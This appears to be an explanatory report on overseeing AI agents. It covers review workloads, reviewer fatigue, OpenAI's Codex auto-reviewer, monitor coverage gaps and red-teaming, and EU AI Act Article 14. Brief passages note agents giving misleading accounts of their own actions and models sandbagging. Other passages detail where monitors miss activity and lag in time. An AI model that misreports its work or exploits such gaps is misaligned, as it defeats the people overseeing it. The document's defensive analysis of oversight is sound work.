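| Method | Alerts for people | Hours of review | Harmful actions found per day |
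|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 1,002 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Review a random tenth of alerts | 100 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Monitor only the riskiest 5% of actions | 52 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Make the monitor less sensitive | 101 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Have a second model screen the alerts | 102 | 10 | 1.8 |

Random sampling works well for estimating how many alerts are false, but it misses nine in ten harmful actions, so it is a poor way to find rare harm. Reducing the monitor's sensitivity misses fewer of them. A more accurate monitor could reduce false alarms without missing more harmful actions, but the company would have to find or build one.

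Monitoring only risky actions looks best mainly because of the assumption that they account for 90% of the harm. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact. But sorting actions correctly is difficult. For example, changing a supplier's bank details can look like routine record-keeping but may divert the next payment.

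The second model finds as many harmful actions as the risk tier but needs twice as much human time. It would do worse if it missed the same kinds of harmful actions as the first monitor, and AI judges often miss the same things.

A company can work out whether a more thorough method is worth its cost. Reviewing every alert takes 95 hours a day more than monitoring only the riskiest actions and finds one extra harmful action every five days, so each extra discovery takes 475 hours. At $50 an hour, reviewing every alert is worthwhile only if the average harmful action that the cheaper method misses would cost more than about $24,000.

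Combining the methods by using the less sensitive monitor on only the riskiest 5% of actions would reduce human review to under 40 minutes a day, but it would find only 1.3 of the two harmful actions on average.

### Reviewers under load

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people often won't, and that working with automated systems makes people worse at overseeing those systems. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. In one study the paper cites, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

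Operators' skills can also fade. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are less prepared when they have to take over. For example, a clerk who has not matched an invoice by hand for a year may struggle to spot a subtle forgery.

Tired reviewers could make the agents worse. If developers use approvals as training data, a reviewer who accepts any confident summary teaches the agent to write confident summaries. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but don't claim that anyone has measured it in a working system.

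Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. Automation bias is well established, but many of the reports about AI agents are people's own accounts of losing concentration. A brain activity study it cites looked at essay writing, not oversight. The paper also gives no estimate of how many harmful actions a reviewer misses at a given workload.

One objection is that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes overseeing an agent harder, but people may still learn to do it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but note that an explanation can be wrong and that no interface offsets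 the effects of hours of continuous reviewing.

A company can measure how well its own reviewers perform without settling this debate. Real cases are too rare for this, since each reviewer in the example sees only two or three a month. But the company can add known harmful actions to the queue, as both Mitchell and colleagues and Reid and colleagues recommend. Adding three a day for each reviewer would give about 60 results per reviewer in a month. A reviewer who caught 45 of them would be missing about a quarter. The extra alerts would take the 17 reviewers about five hours a day in total.

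These tests work only if the planted actions resemble real ones. Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases. Experts with plenty of time would decide the right answer, and the company would compare it with reviewers' decisions under a normal workload. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for other purposes.

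Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting each reviewer's workload. When alerts exceed the limit, the company slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. In the example, five reviewers who can each handle 60 alerts a day could cover 60,000 daily actions, the work of 300 agents. Running all 1,000 agents would require more reviewers, a better monitor or some other way to reduce alerts.

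Other remedies are meant to keep reviewers alert and skilled. Reviewers can record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related actions as a batch, take regular breaks and do some of the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer should not benefit from approving an action. These measures take time, and early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

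### Leaving people fewer decisions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI reduced the number of approvals its coding agent, Codex, needs from users. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit some of them and run local commands. Anything beyond those limits needs approval, which now comes from a separate reviewing agent instead of the user.

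In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after three. Without the reviewing agent, users would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three. At three stops per 10,000 actions, the 1,000 agents in the example would stop for a person 60 times a day. Handling those stops would take six hours at six minutes each.

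No person judged the 713 approved actions, so the snapshot shows the human time the method saves but not the harm it lets through. OpenAI says the reviewer catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped. The ratios also depend on the task and the sandbox's settings.

Still, asking a person every time may not be safer in practice. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent requests frustrate users, and that some switch to a mode in which the environment enforces no limits. An automated reviewer is better than having no limits, even if it misses some dangerous actions.

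Stricter limits on permissions and speed also help reviewers. If the invoice agents can't edit bank details, nobody has to review such edits, but staff have to make the changes. Sending payments in a daily batch gives reviewers more time, but it doesn't reduce the number of alerts unless reviewers can judge related payments together.

A coordinator can also summarise what its team has done. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) treats human attention as a scarce resource and argues that people need short accounts of agents' goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. If 100 teams each produced a daily summary that took six minutes to read, reading them all would take ten hours a day.

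A summary may leave out the one action that mattered. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing summaries with the raw logs, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. A safer design would have an ordinary program list the payments, changed accounts and blocked actions directly from the log, so that the coordinator only has to explain them.

### Who checks the monitors?

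If a model reviews the agents, something has to review that model, and a third model would need review too. METR's investigators had this problem when they used AI to study the hack. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators still had doubts about the accuracy of the AI's findings when they finished. In the study that OpenTools describes, models detected sandbagging (deliberately poor performance) only 71% to 81% of the time, and all the cases were artificial.

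One reply is that checking a monitor takes far less work than doing the monitoring. As with the forged invoices, about 300 prepared cases are enough to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions like those in the test. The same number is enough whether it watches 1,000 agents or 10,000. The company has to repeat the test when the monitor or the agents' behaviour changes, but not when it adds more agents of the same kind.

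Another reply is to use different kinds of checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers followed by a human response. It starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, then uses a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat it.

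These replies show that automated monitoring doesn't require an endless series of monitors. But a test with known cases covers only the kinds of harm someone has thought of, and layers that use similar models may miss the same actions. The company therefore still needs the simple program that enforces payment limits.

### Actions that no monitor sees

A monitor can't flag an action that never reaches it. If a company monitors 90% of its agents' actions and the monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones it checks, it catches 85.5% of all harmful actions. Improving the monitor's catch rate to 99% raises the total only to about 89%, while using the original monitor on every action would raise it to 95%. These figures assume that harmful actions are equally common among monitored and unmonitored actions.

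It is hard to monitor everything a growing system does, because each new tool, agent or connection can create activity that the monitor doesn't receive. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside review of the system as it stood in July 2026, found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring some of its agent activity. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

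The reported share of activity that is monitored depends on which activity is counted. Blockchain News reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives METR's later estimates that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of another class of agent traffic was. The estimates for that class were very uncertain. In the example with two harmful actions a day, coverage of 75% to 94% would leave one unmonitored every two to eight days.

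A gap in coverage also lowers the alert count, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. Comparing the monitor's log with an independent record helps prevent this mistake. If the bank's records list 5,000 payments and the monitor's log lists only 4,600, the company knows that 400 went unmonitored.

The speed of monitoring also matters. The earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of completion. In that time, 1,000 agents working around the clock take about 4,200 actions. That delay may be acceptable when agents draft documents, but not when they make instant bank transfers.

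### What Article 14 will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026), so Article 14 does not yet apply to them as of December 2026.

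Many agents will fall outside it even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but agents that process invoices count as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action.

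Chains of agents make these duties harder to meet. Suppose a lead recruitment agent has one agent read applications, another rank them and a third send emails. A recruiter may have to combine the records of all four to explain a rejection. Correcting a wrong ranking doesn't undo the emails already sent. A stop button that halts only the lead agent could leave the email agent running.

Reid and colleagues recommend that when an agent is shut down, every agent it has started should shut down too, and that each of those agents should expire after a set time in case the shutdown signal fails. They also say an agent should pass on only the permissions a task needs, and the system should check the agent's authority again before each important action.

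The Act also divides responsibility between a high-risk system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must monitor the system, suspend it when certain risks arise, and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to carry out a provider's more complex measures. Providers may also get too little information from the developer of the underlying model.

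Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can feasibly stop or reverse its actions. They describe the difficulty fairly, but the law can also limit what companies build. If nobody can safely stop a chain of recruitment agents, the provider may have to shorten the chain, slow it down or delay the rejection emails. Similarly, Nannini and colleagues say that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so providers had to judge for themselves how much delegation the law allows.
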